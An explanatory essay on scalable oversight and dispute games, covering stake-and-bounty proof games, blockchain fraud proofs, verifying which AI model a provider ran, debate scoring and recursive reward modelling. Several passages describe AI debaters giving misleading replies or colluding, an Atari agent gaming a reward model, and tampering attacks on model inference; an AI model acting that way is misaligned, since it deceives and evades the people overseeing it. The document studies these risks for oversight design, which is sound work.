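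Other methods face a similar limit. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof can efficiently check every computation that relies on an oracle. If the result depends on all of the oracle's answers, and these are numerous and unpredictable, the checker has to verify every one. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the judge return the prover to an earlier state, but it also requires that the result stay the same when a small share of the answers are wrong.

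Computer-checked proofs may avoid this problem for mathematical sub-claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover could supply these proofs, leaving the game to deal with the sub-claims that rest on human judgment. This could also work for the 1,000 functions if someone can formally state what counts as leaking a password.

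## Do stakes and fees make each side do only the work that is needed?

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the rules fix how many questions the challenger asks. In SPRIG (Smart Proofs via Recursive Information Gathering), the proof-checking game of Carré and colleagues, the challenger decides how many to ask and must put up money for each one. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money, collects the payments and enforces the deadlines, so the players don't have to trust each other or a referee.

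The prover begins with a sketch of its proof, written as a short list of formal statements. One example in the paper is a proof that there are infinitely many primes. N! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to N.

1. For every N of at least 2, no number from 2 to N divides N! + 1.
2. Therefore, for every N there is a prime larger than N.
3. Therefore, there are infinitely many primes.

A challenger who doubts the second statement can ask for more detail. The prover might answer that any prime factor of N! + 1 must be larger than N, and the challenger can then question that answer. After a fixed number of levels (the paper suggests nine), the prover has to supply a proof that a computer can check, and the result of that check settles the dispute. A prover who misses a deadline or exceeds the length limit loses. The prover has to write out the details of the first and third statements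 only if someone asks about them.

The prover puts up a stake with its claim, and the challenger puts up a bounty with each question. The prover collects the bounty if it can answer; otherwise, the challenger takes the stake and gets its bounty back. In the full protocol, anyone may ask or answer, so a third party who understands the argument can answer a question and earn the bounty.

### When does a question pay?

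Suppose the challenger thinks there is a probability g that the prover can't fill in a certain step. On average, a question about that step earns

g × stake − (1 − g) × bounty

The challenger's expected payoff from questioning a step is positive when g, the chance that the step has a hidden gap, is greater than bounty/(bounty + stake). With a bounty of 5 and a stake of 45, the break-even chance is 5/50, or 10%. The challenger should therefore question a step with a 15% chance of a hidden gap but not one with a 5% chance.

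The prover also has a reason to be brief. Carré and colleagues point out that unrequested detail is wasted work if the proof is right, and makes the mistake easier to spot if it is wrong. But a sketch that is too terse invites questions and leaves third parties unable to help defend it.

The break-even rule applies to one step at a time, but a reader wants to know whether the whole proof holds. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, each with an independent 5% chance of a gap. The chance of at least one gap is about 64%, yet no single question is worth asking, because the stake would have to exceed 95 to make a 5% doubt worth pursuing.

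A stake that large may deter honest provers, who could lose it over a notation error. Carré and colleagues suggest starting with a low stake and raising it over time. Challengers compete to be first, so one of them would point out an obvious mistake while the stake was still low, and provers would lose the higher stake only for mistakes that take longer to find.

### A model with two rounds of questions

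Carré and colleagues analyse a small version of the game, with one prover, one challenger and at most two questions, to find out how the payments affect behaviour. The prover has a proof and knows the probability that it is valid, meaning that it can be expanded into a machine-checked proof. The challenger knows only that this probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The prover decides whether to post the proof. If the challenger asks a first question, the prover learns whether the proof is valid and then either replies or gives up. After a reply, the challenger can ask a second question, which sends the dispute to the machine checker.

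In the baseline version, acceptance is worth 10 to the prover if nobody asks a question and 40 if somebody does. Both bounties and the stake on the prover's reply are 5. The stake on the original claim, S, varies.

| How the game ends | Prover receives | Challenger receives |
|---|---|---|
| The prover doesn't post | 0 | 0 |
| The challenger asks nothing | 10 | 0 |
| The prover gives up after the first question | −S | S |
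| The prover replies and the challenger stops | 45 | −5 |
| The second question shows that the proof is valid | 50 | −10 |
| The second question shows that it is not | −(S + 5) | S + 5 |

The appropriate solution concept is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player does as well as it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly from the moves it sees. Posting a proof is therefore evidence that it is right. If only provers with at least a 23% chance of being right post, the average chance among posted proofs is about 62%, compared with 50% among all provers.

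For any set of payments, the model has exactly one such equilibrium, in which the challenger asks the first question always, sometimes, or never. If the challenger ever asks it, only a sufficiently confident prover posts. A prover with a valid proof always answers the first question, while one without sometimes bluffs by answering anyway. The challenger then asks the second question often enough to make bluffing no better than giving up.

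According to the published formulas, the challenger asks nothing when S is below about 13.5 and always asks when S is above about 33. But the formula for the challenger's payoff contains a slip. It treats every bluff as costing the challenger its bounty, although the challenger goes on to expose most bluffs and collect both stakes. Correcting this lowers the two limits to about 8.7 and 14. The equilibrium still takes the same three forms, and the results at four different stakes are as follows:

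| Stake S | Chance of a first question | Confidence a prover needs to post | Share of valid proofs posted and accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 62% | 7% | 99.6% | 75% |
| 15 | 100% | 23% | 95% | 98.5% |
| 35 | 100% | 41% | 83% | 99.4% |

A higher stake makes accepted proofs more reliable but also keeps more valid proofs out. Carré and colleagues recommend the smallest stake that makes the first question certain. A lower stake lets many more invalid proofs through, and a higher one discourages provers for little gain in reliability. They also consider accepting an invalid proof worse than rejecting a valid one, because others may build on the invalid proof, while a prover can rewrite a rejected valid proof and try again.

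In the first row, acceptance is no evidence that a proof is valid. With a stake of 5, the challenger never asks, every prover posts, and the game accepts every proof. Half of the proofs are valid, the same share as before the game. An observer who sees only that a proof was accepted unchallenged can't tell whether everyone found it convincing or whether questions were too expensive.

The model gives less support to the hope that the game avoids unnecessary work. Carré and colleagues expect disputes to reach the machine rarely, if ever, because the side that is wrong should give up first. In the model, a prover who discovers that its proof is invalid gives up about two thirds of the time when the stake is 15. But the challenger can't tell the remaining bluffs from valid replies, so it asks the second question 92% of the time. As a result, 92% of the valid proofs posted end up as full machine-checked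 proofs.

A larger stake on the reply would reduce this work, because the challenger could deter bluffing with fewer questions. Raising that stake from 5 to 60, with S still at 15, lowers the share of posted valid proofs that reach the machine to 50%. The share of accepted proofs that are valid falls only from 98.5% to 97%.

These figures come from a game with two levels and no choice of which step to question, so they don't predict how a real dispute would go. Carré and colleagues say that the model can't show whether disputes would usually end at the top, at the machine level or in between.

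### Questions and proofs in bad faith

Carré and colleagues also list ways to abuse the game and the payments or limits that should discourage each one. A carpet-bomber, for example, questions every step at once, hoping the prover will run out of time and forfeit the stake. The defence is to set a bounty that isn't too small compared with the stake and to give the prover enough time to reply.

If a valid proof has 20 steps, the stake is 45 and the bounty is 5, an attacker who questions every step must deposit 100. The attacker gets back the bounties on any questions the prover fails to answer in time, but it can win the stake only once, so it profits only if the prover misses at least 12 of the 20 deadlines. If the bounty were 1, a single missed deadline would be enough.

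A nitpicker asks for more and more detail until the dispute reaches the machine, perhaps to delay a rival's result while it prepares its own. Higher bounties make this more expensive. Nine questions at 5 each would cost the nitpicker 45, paid to the prover, though a rival with enough money might think the delay worth it. The designer can set deadlines on the assumption that some disputes will reach the machine. The prover can also shorten the dispute by dividing its proof into steps of similar difficulty, so that none needs many more levels than the others.

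An evasive prover hides one step it can't prove among many intricate steps it can prove. It hopes to get the proof accepted and to collect bounties from challengers who question the wrong steps. This resembles an obfuscated argument, except that the prover knows where the gap is.

Suppose the challenger is sure that exactly one of 20 steps has a gap but doesn't know which. If it asked about the steps one by one, it would waste 9.5 questions on average before finding the gap. Those questions would cost 47.5 in bounties, more than the stake of 45 it could win, so the search wouldn't be profitable. If the rules allowed only ten steps, it would waste 4.5 questions on average, at a cost of 22.5, and the search would be profitable. With 20 steps, a stake of 90 would also make it profitable. The recommended defences are therefore a larger stake, more time for questions, a shorter maximum length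 and fewer levels.

Some of these settings work against each other. Doubling the bounty to 10 would discourage carpet-bombing, but it would also eliminate the average profit from searching ten steps for a hidden gap. A short length limit exposes evasive provers but may exclude honest proofs that need to be longer.

A prover can also pose as a challenger. It might question its own dubious steps and wait until the last moment to answer, so that other challengers think someone else is about to win the stake and don't check. The prover loses little by doing this because the bounty goes back to it. Carré and colleagues again suggest adjusting the stakes and deadlines, but they discuss attacks only informally and don't prove that any one setting stops all of them.

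### The cost of looking

A challenger would normally read the proof before deciding whether to ask a question, which takes time. The two-question model leaves this time out, since its challenger cannot study the proof and decides only from the payments and the prover's moves. Carré and colleagues also examined a one-round version in which the challenger can pay for private information about the proof. That version had several equilibria, which made its outcome hard to predict, and they left it out of the main analysis.

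A standard inspection game shows the effect of the cost of checking. Suppose checking a claim costs the challenger 1 and always reveals whether the claim is false. A prover caught cheating pays the challenger a stake of 50, and an uncaught cheater gains 10. Each cell gives the challenger's payoff first and the prover's second.

| | Honest claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Check | −1, 0 | 49, −50 |
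| Don't check | 0, 0 | 0, 10 |

If the prover were always honest, the challenger would stop checking to save the 1 that a check costs. The prover would then start to cheat, which would make checking worthwhile again. In equilibrium, the challenger therefore checks some of the time and the prover cheats some of the time, which requires both checking and cheating to break even on average. Checking breaks even when 1/50 of claims, or 2%, are false. Cheating breaks even when the challenger checks one claim in six, because the prover then loses 50 a sixth of the time and gains 10 otherwise.

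About one claim in 60 is then both false and unchecked. Changing how much the prover gains from undetected cheating doesn't alter the share of false claims. If that gain were 40 instead of 10, the challenger would check 44% of claims, but 2% would still be false. To reduce that share, the designer has to make checking cheaper or pay the challenger more for finding a false claim. Raising the stake from 50 to 500 would lower the share of false claims to 0.2% and the rate of checking to about 2%, provided the challenger receives the whole stake. If the contract destroyed half of the original stake of 50, 4% of claims would be false.

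Honest mistakes can also give challengers a reason to check. If provers made honest mistakes in more than 2% of their claims, checking every claim would be profitable even if no one cheated. As provers became more careful, challengers would check less, and cheating would become attractive again.

If the challenger could commit to checking slightly more than one claim in six, the prover would have no reason to cheat. Conitzer's analysis describes this advantage of commitment. But the challenger would then never win a stake and would lose about a sixth of a unit per claim, so someone else would have to pay the challenger.

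### The verifier's dilemma

Blockchain researchers ran into the same problem. Computers called miners compete to add the next block of transactions to the shared record, and the winner earns a reward. The other miners are supposed to check the new block before building on it. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues, 2020) notes that miners on the Ethereum blockchain received nothing for checking blocks.

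Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this problem the verifier's dilemma in *Demystifying incentives in the consensus computer*. A miner that checks a block carefully falls behind in the race for the next reward. One that skips the check may build on an invalid block and lose its reward if the others reject that block. Luu and colleagues conclude that rational miners have good reason to accept blocks nobody has validated. The danger grows with the computation a check requires. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) attribute a July 2015 split in the Bitcoin blockchain to this dilemma in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*.

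Their own system, TrueBit, lets people pay strangers on the internet to run large computations. A solver does the work, and anyone may check the result and challenge it. The two sides then narrow their dispute to a single step, much as in the halving game, and the blockchain's miners check that step. Settling a dispute therefore takes the miners little work, but somebody first has to look for errors.

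Teutsch and Reitwießner considered and rejected two simple kinds of payment. A fee for checking attracts people but gives them no reason to check properly, because they get the same fee if they just report that all is well. A reward for finding errors encourages proper checking only if people expect to find some. If solvers almost never make mistakes, nobody will spend computing time looking for them.

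### Planting errors

TrueBit rewards checkers for finding errors and makes sure there are errors to find. Each solver prepares a correct and an incorrect result. About once in every thousand tasks, at random, TrueBit requires the solver to publish the incorrect one and pays it for doing so. A checker that reports this forced error wins a jackpot. Nobody can tell in advance which tasks contain a forced error, so a checker that wants the jackpot has to examine every task.

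In the inspection game, if a check costs 1 and one task in 1,000 contains a planted error, a jackpot above 1,000 makes checking worthwhile even if nobody cheats, so a solver that does cheat will almost certainly get caught. A jackpot of 500 would cover half the cost of checking on average. Checking would then be worthwhile if 1% of claims were false, compared with 2% without a jackpot.

Planting errors makes checking attractive, but checking is still expensive. A jackpot of 1,000 paid once in 1,000 tasks averages 1 per task, which is the price of one full check. TrueBit would fund the jackpot by taxing the people who submit tasks. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that the tax would have to be 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the computation, which would add $50 to $500 to the price of a $10 computation.

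The tax is high partly because relying on a single checker per task would not be safe enough. The jackpot also shrinks rapidly as more people claim it, to discourage groups from sharing an error they have found, and people may want extra pay because the rewards are infrequent. The lower estimate already exceeds the price of having four other people repeat the computation, but simple repetition would give those people no reason to do the work honestly.

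Large jackpots also attract people who want the money without doing the checking. Teutsch and Reitwießner call forced errors the "Achilles' heel" of their system. If a solver's deposit is 10 units of currency and the expected jackpot is 1,000, the solver could voluntarily publish a false result, challenge it under another name and gain 990. Deposits must therefore be larger than the expected jackpot. The rules must also stop solvers from telling their friends which errors are forced, and make checkers pay for false alarms so that the reward doesn't encourage them to invent errors.

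The same idea could work in SPRIG if someone broke one step of a proof that a computer had already checked. When claims rest on human judgment, it's harder to be sure that a planted error is really an error. Planted errors must also resemble the mistakes provers make on their own, or challengers might learn to spot only the planted ones.

### Giving up when beaten

Any work done after one side knows it has lost is also unnecessary. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski argues that ordinary win-or-lose scoring encourages such work. A player who has run out of honest arguments will certainly lose if it concedes, so it may as well try any misleading reply it can think of that might convince the judge. If both players can always find such replies, whoever speaks last wins.

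Demski proposes having the judge score every reply. A player gets 1 point for a reply that seems to defeat the previous argument, and the player whose argument it defeats loses 2. Conceding scores 0. In his example, somebody asks two AI systems what to do with a $100 bill:

- The first suggests buying a kitten.
- The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing doughnuts to work instead. It gains 1 point and the first loses 2.
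- The first answers that a friend would take the kitten, and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts. It gains 1 point and the second loses 2.
- The second concedes, and both finish on −1. If it had conceded at the start, it would have finished on 0.

The penalty for a defeated reply has to be larger than the reward for making one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the debate ends after any given reply, and that the opponent will otherwise expose a lie. If a reply earned 1 point when made and lost 1 if later defeated, a lie would gain 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points on average. With a penalty of 2, it would lose 0.8 points on average, so conceding is better. Points already lost don't affect this calculation, so a player who has lied once has no reason to keep lying.

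In the comments, Rohin Shah questioned whether this was necessary. If honest arguments eventually leave no misleading reply, an honest first player wins under ordinary scoring too, even if the other side keeps arguing. If every argument, honest or not, has a convincing reply, nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium.

Shah also pointed out that the larger penalty can protect a liar. Suppose the first player lies, and the second knows an honest reply but expects a misleading answer to defeat it 60% of the time. Replying would score 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the second player concedes and the lie goes unchallenged. With a penalty of 1 instead of 2, replying would score 0.4 on average, so the second player would reply.

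Others worried that once the two scores no longer cancel out, the players could collude, doing better together by leaving each other's mistakes alone. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes an earlier warning from Vojtěch Kovařík, who imagined a player noticing a serious flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the player's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. If confusion means a draw, the player will mention the flaw, but if it means that both sides lose, the player may keep quiet. Demski replied that a system trained to consider only the immediate reward for each statement wouldn't learn to collude, though he accepted that a system might develop longer-term aims during training.

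Another commenter imagined a debate in which each reply takes twice as long as the one before, starting at 10 minutes. After four replies, the judge has listened for two and a half hours. Demski's scoring counts a reply of 80 minutes the same as one of 10, so it does nothing to limit the length of replies.

Demski eventually conceded most of Shah's points and added a note to the essay saying he had not given much of an argument for the new scoring. He still thought that misleading replies, even if they always exist, might be harder to find during training than honest ones. But if so, liars would tend to lose under ordinary scoring too.

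His scheme also shares a difficulty with the inspection game. If both players are honest, the second concedes immediately, so the system gets little practice at answering dishonest objections and may be unprepared when one comes up.

Shah's objections concern which side wins, so they don't rule out charging for each move. A liar who is bound to lose can still waste the other side's time. SPRIG discourages this without a separate penalty for being refuted, because a prover who bluffs puts a second stake at risk and a challenger who persists pays another bounty. Its disputes also have to end, since the number of levels is fixed and a computer checks the last one. When a person judges the debate instead, a convincing but false final reply can still win.

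## Can a cheat with more money or compute wear the honest side down?

A dispute about a computation doesn't need a human judge, because a computer can check the last step. A client with a weak computer can hire two servers to run the same program and, if their results differ, have them play a short game that exposes a server that is wrong. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum worked out such a game in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011). The method takes its name from a longer version of the paper, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). The client gets the correct answer as long as one server is honest, whereas a majority vote fails if most servers cheat.

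### Forty halvings

Suppose the program takes 2^40 steps, or about 1.1 trillion. The servers agree on the starting state, meaning everything in the computer's memory, but disagree about the final one. A state may fill gigabytes, so each server sends only a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice no other state will match. The dispute then narrows as in the 2018 halving game, except that both servers report a hash for each midpoint. If the two hashes match, the servers first disagree in the second half; otherwise, in the first. After 40 halvings, one step remains, and the referee runs it and rejects any server whose result doesn't match.

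The referee compares 40 pairs of hashes and runs one step out of a trillion. Unlike in the 2018 game, the client picks a program that the servers can run, so an honest server can work out every state and a cheat can't hide a flaw from it. Even a server that saved no intermediate states would only need to rerun half the program for the first midpoint, a quarter for the second and so on, which adds up to less than one more run.

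Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for Windows programs and found it practical on commercial cloud servers. But a cheat can make up its hashes without running anything, which matters when one honest party faces thousands of false claims.

### A crowd of false claims

Optimistic rollups, which process transactions cheaply outside a blockchain such as Ethereum, rely on this game. A rollup posts its results to Ethereum, which accepts them after a waiting period unless somebody posts a different result. Ethereum referees any dispute. If anyone may take part, an attacker can post false results under as many names as it can pay for.

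*Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, a post by a contributor to the rollup project Cartesi, explains why an attacker may be willing to pay a lot. If Ethereum accepts a false result, the attacker could take all the money in the rollup, but an honest defender who wins gets none of it. The attacker can try to use up the defender's computing power, budget for transaction fees or money for deposits. The defender gets its deposits back after winning, but it loses the dispute if it runs out of money first.

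The original game works badly when there are many cheats. If the matches take place one after another, 1,000 cheats can cause 1,000 rounds of delay. If the matches all take place at once, the honest server has to play all 1,000 of them.

Honest parties couldn't share this work either, because a cheat could post the correct result and then lose on purpose by giving a false midpoint. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could stall Arbitrum, a large rollup. One attacker posts a false result while its accomplices back the true one, and the accomplices then lose to the attacker one by one, as slowly as possible. With N deposits, they can delay the rollup by about 2N challenge periods of roughly a week each, so ten deposits would delay it by about 20 weeks. Arbitrum therefore let only approved parties take part at first.

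Cartesi and Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum, independently arrived at the same remedy. Each claim must include a single hash that commits its backers to every state of the computation, and they must later prove that each midpoint fits this commitment. Nobody can then defend a true claim with false midpoints. Honest parties can all defend the same claim without trusting each other, and they need only one deposit between them.

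### Fighting every claim at once

Offchain Labs and Cartesi disagree about how to match the true claim against the false ones. Both have a commercial interest in the answer, and their own researchers produced most of the published figures.

Both designs assume that an attacker can keep honest transactions out of Ethereum for up to a week in total. In BoLD, the Offchain Labs design, the honest side fights all false claims at the same time, so a dispute takes at most two challenge periods no matter how many false claims there are. The honest side's costs still grow with the number of false claims.

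Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, calculates the best deposit for the simplest version of BoLD, which he helped to design. If each claim requires a deposit of B, an attacker with a budget of T can file T/B false claims. If refuting each one costs P, the honest side needs

(T/B) × P + B

If the deposit B is larger, an attacker with funds T can afford fewer false claims, but the honest side has to pay a deposit too. If the honest side also spends P countering each false claim, the total it needs is lowest when B = √(TP), and that total is 2√(TP). Shoup puts P at 1.3 ether, the currency of Ethereum. Against an attacker with 3 million ether, the best deposit is about 2,000 ether and the honest side needs about 4,000.

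The version that Arbitrum has used since February 2025 requires much more. Hashing the state after every step would take too much computation, so the players first find a long disputed stretch, then a shorter one within it, then a single step. They must make new deposits at each of these three levels. An attacker who makes N false claims at one level can force the honest side to make N deposits at the next.

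Each deposit must be several times larger than the one below it to keep the attacker's costs several times higher than the honest side's. Arbitrum's documentation recommends deposits of 3,600, 555 and 79 ether. According to its calculations, attackers then have to spend $6.46 for every $1 spent on defence, so the honest side would need about $155 million to resist attackers who spend $1 billion. Raising the ratio to 1,000 would require a deposit of a million ether, then worth $2.56 billion, to open a challenge.

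### Letting the cheats fight each other

Cartesi's design avoids this problem by making false claims compete with each other. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) describes a tournament that sorts the claims into groups of four. Each claim plays the other three and gets a strike unless it wins all its matches. After each round, the tournament groups claims with similar numbers of strikes and eliminates any claim that has reached 21 strikes.

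A strike doesn't prove that a claim is false, because an attacker may have blocked the honest side's moves. Each strike caused this way takes at least eight hours of blocking, so 21 strikes would use up the whole week. Cartesi's earlier tournament allowed for blocking separately in every match and could take 20 weeks or more. Dave spreads the allowance over the whole dispute.

The honest side never plays more than three matches at a time, at about 0.05 ether each. Against a million false claims, the dispute takes up to 47 rounds, so the honest side's expenses are

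3 × 0.05 × 47 ≈ 7 ether

It also needs a deposit of 3 ether, while the attacker loses 3 million. Nehab and colleagues compare the designs for an attack of this size:

| | Honest side's deposit (ether) | Honest side's expenses (ether) | Delay | How honest costs grow with the attacker's budget T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks | log T |
| BoLD, one level | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week | √T, with the best deposit |
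| BoLD, three levels | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week | T |

In BoLD, an attacker can overwhelm an honest side that has too little money, but in Dave an attacker can realistically only cause delay. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) describes another tournament, in which the honest side pays for later deposits with the rewards from earlier rounds, so the capital it needs at the start stays the same however many challengers there are.

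The five-week delay for Dave assumes that the attacker blocks no transactions. If the attacker uses its full week of blocking, the delay is about seven weeks by the designers' figures. The designers found the worst case by computer, using an attack strategy that was the best in every smaller case they searched, but the limit they prove for a million claims is about 312 rounds, or nearly eight months. *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, a post introducing the design, advertises three weeks for an attack costing 1 million ether. That matches a faster variant that the designers have yet to analyse fully. The standard version would take almost five weeks.

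Shoup's main objection is that causing delays in Dave costs too little. Even in the faster variant, one false claim with a 3-ether deposit adds 1.75 days. If users were trying to withdraw all of the million ether that Arbitrum held in April 2025, that delay would cost them about 240 ether in lost interest at 5% a year. Shoup later estimated the loss on an ordinary week's withdrawals at only about 1.4 ether, which is less than the deposit. The deposit therefore looks too small for a mass withdrawal but adequate on most days.

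Shoup also proposes a way to cap the honest side's costs. Once an attacker has filed about ten false claims, the honest side stops playing and posts a cryptographic proof of the entire result, which Ethereum can check directly. By his estimate, the honest side then never needs more than 1.8 ether, whatever the attacker's budget. Proving every result this way could cost about $14 million a year, so the game is still useful for avoiding proofs when nobody is attacking.

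### Did the provider run the right model?

A company that sells access to an AI model could save money by quietly running a smaller or less precise one. The customer usually can't tell, because the answers still look plausible. A dispute game can settle whether the provider ran the stated model on the stated input.

Cryptographic proofs are a much less attractive fallback here than in Shoup's scheme. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) estimate that proving a computation takes at least 10,000 times as much work as running it. Proving a single pass of a network with only 125 million parameters takes over a minute.

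Verde, developed largely by the company Gensyn AI, uses refereed delegation instead. Two providers train or run the same model. If their results differ, the referee finds the first training step where they disagree, and then the first operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee redoes only this operation, which takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model.

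Each provider saves its state at regular intervals during training so that it doesn't have to rerun all of it if there is a dispute. With 20 saved states at each level of the search, it reruns less than 6% of the training and, for a model with 8 billion parameters, needs a few hundred gigabytes of storage. With 100, it reruns about 1% but needs a few terabytes.

The guarantee still requires at least one honest provider. If every provider cheats, the referee accepts one of their false results. Arun and colleagues therefore want a large pool of providers that are unlikely to collude or to share a faulty data centre.

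### When honest machines disagree

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, rounding removes each small number and the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1.01.

Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine them in different orders. Two honest providers can therefore get slightly different results, and even a tiny difference changes the hash. The referee would trace the dispute to a harmless rounding difference and might then reject an honest provider.

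Verde prevents this by making every machine add numbers in the same order, which slows the machines down:

| Model and processor | Extra time to run | Extra time to train |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, T4 (16 GB) | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

With two providers, running the 8-billion-parameter model takes about four times as much computation as one ordinary run. That is a lot for routine use but far less than a cryptographic proof needs. The tests used 32-bit numbers and a single processor per provider. Large models often run at lower precision and across many processors, and Arun and colleagues left coordinating several processors to future work.

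Another design, *opML* (2024), gets consistent results by using fixed-point numbers or doing the rounding in software. It narrows a dispute to one machine instruction. Only one provider has to run the model unless somebody challenges the result, so *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) estimates that it costs about as much as an ordinary run. That estimate excludes the work of anyone who reruns the model to look for errors, so the verifier's dilemma remains. The result also typically takes seven days to become final, and the game requires a full record of the computation, which could reveal a user's private prompt.

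A third approach is to allow small differences. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each operation's results varied across four types of processor and allowed differences up to three times as large. A challenger reruns the model and can open a dispute if the provider's result falls outside the limits. The method added only 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. No disputes arose in 1,000 honest runs of each model tested.

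Tolerances give a cheat some room to tamper with the calculation. Yao and colleagues tested this by making many small changes inside a model, each within the limits, to try to force a different output. When they used mathematical worst-case limits on rounding, up to 12.6% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded. Tighter limits that hold with very high probability reduced this to at most 2.4%. With the measured limits, none of the attacks succeeded on any of the three models they tested. A cleverer attack might still work, but the result suggests that allowing for harmless rounding leaves very little room for cheating.

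The referee can check the mathematical limits by itself, but enforcing the measured limits requires a committee that reruns the disputed operation and votes. This further weakens the guarantee, because most of the committee must be honest and a single honest participant is no longer enough. Challengers also need about as much computing power as the provider.

### A correct run can give a wrong answer

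All these games certify only that the computation ran as declared, not that the answer is true or good. If a model outputs "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, a provider that ran the model correctly will win any dispute about that output.

The methods for resisting many cheats also depend on a single correct record of the computation. Honest parties can commit to it in advance, and any two different claims must diverge at a step that a machine can check. Debates that rest on human judgment, such as whether a medical study has a serious flaw, have no such record, so Dave's low costs don't carry over to them.

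*Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the approach from checking how a model ran to judging how well it performs. A learner with limited resources questions two competing provers, one of them honest, and can judge a model's quality more accurately and with fewer resources than it could alone. The provers may have more computing power, know more about the model or have access to the correct answers. The method requires a ground truth to measure the model against.

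## How does recursive reward modelling divide the work, and what if a helper lies?

A machine can settle a dispute about a computation, but not one about whether a research paper is any good. Recursive reward modelling leaves that judgment to a person and trains AI helpers to make it easier. Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed the method as a research direction in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) and stressed that it might fail.

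In basic reward modelling, a person rates some of an AI system's work. A reward model learns to predict these ratings, and the system trains to get high predicted ratings, so the person doesn't have to rate every attempt. This makes sense only if judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues think this is true of many tasks, but some results are too technical or too long for a person to judge alone. The recursive version therefore uses systems trained on easier tasks to help people rate harder ones.

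### A research paper in two levels

One of their examples is a system that runs experiments and writes them up. For a social science paper, two levels could look like this:

1. A helper reads the log of a study and reports anything improper, for example that somebody computed 300 subgroup statistics and published only the most surprising one. People check each report against the log, which takes a few minutes, and rate it.
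2. A reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the helper trains on its predictions.
3. Another system, the author, carries out studies and writes papers. People rate the papers with the helper's reports in front of them.
4. A new reward model learns from these assisted ratings, and the author trains on its predictions.

The author could then help people rate whole research programmes, and the cycle would repeat. With each level, people do a smaller share of the evaluation and rely more on the helpers.

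People also decide how to split up the evaluation, and they must not leave anything out. If no helper reads the logs, a paper's rating won't depend on how the author got the results, and training may push the author to fish for surprising ones. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could list the things to check while another looks for omissions.

### The method as a game

Leike explains a simple version as a game. One agent proposes a plan x, and another names the largest weakness y in it. The person decides whether y really is a weakness and how serious it is, and then passes or fails the plan. The proposer, or prover, wins if the plan passes, and the critic, or challenger, wins if it fails. If φ(x, y) means that the plan passes after the person has heard the objection, the prover can be sure of winning when

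∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

In words, there is a plan that passes for every objection. Each further level adds another "there is" or "for every", much as each further move does in debate.

The two methods divide the work differently:

| | Recursive reward modelling | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who breaks the task down | People divide the evaluation among helpers | The players choose what to claim and what to dispute |
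| What the helpers or players examine | Every aspect of the result | One line of argument |
| What a person judges | The whole result, using the helpers' reports | The end of that line of argument |
| Human work in training | Ratings at every level | Rulings on some of the debates |
| Work for each later answer | One run of the trained system | One run, or a debate without a human judge |

Recursive reward modelling can require a lot of human work at the start. If there were five levels, each needing 2,000 ratings, and each rating took 50 minutes, people would spend about 8,300 hours. That would average half a minute per answer over a million later answers.

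The ratings may not stay useful throughout training. Leike and colleagues describe an Atari experiment in which an agent trained against a reward model that no longer received human feedback. The predicted score kept rising while the true score collapsed. People therefore have to keep rating work while the system trains, so they can correct the loopholes it finds.

### Do critics help people?

OpenAI tested the first level of the scheme in two studies. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries of stories and articles. People who saw eight model-written criticisms found about 50% more flaws. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted to mislead readers. Even with an honest helper, people found these flaws only 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help.

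In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT to review code, using programs into which contractors had inserted bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred model-written criticism to human criticism in 63% of cases. A human review took around 50 minutes.

They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was substantial. Without the critic, a second person gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem.

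CriticGPT also invented bugs, and the versions that found more real bugs invented more. People working with CriticGPT invented fewer than it did alone. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance between real and invented bugs would be best for training, and they called their method only the first step of recursive reward modelling.

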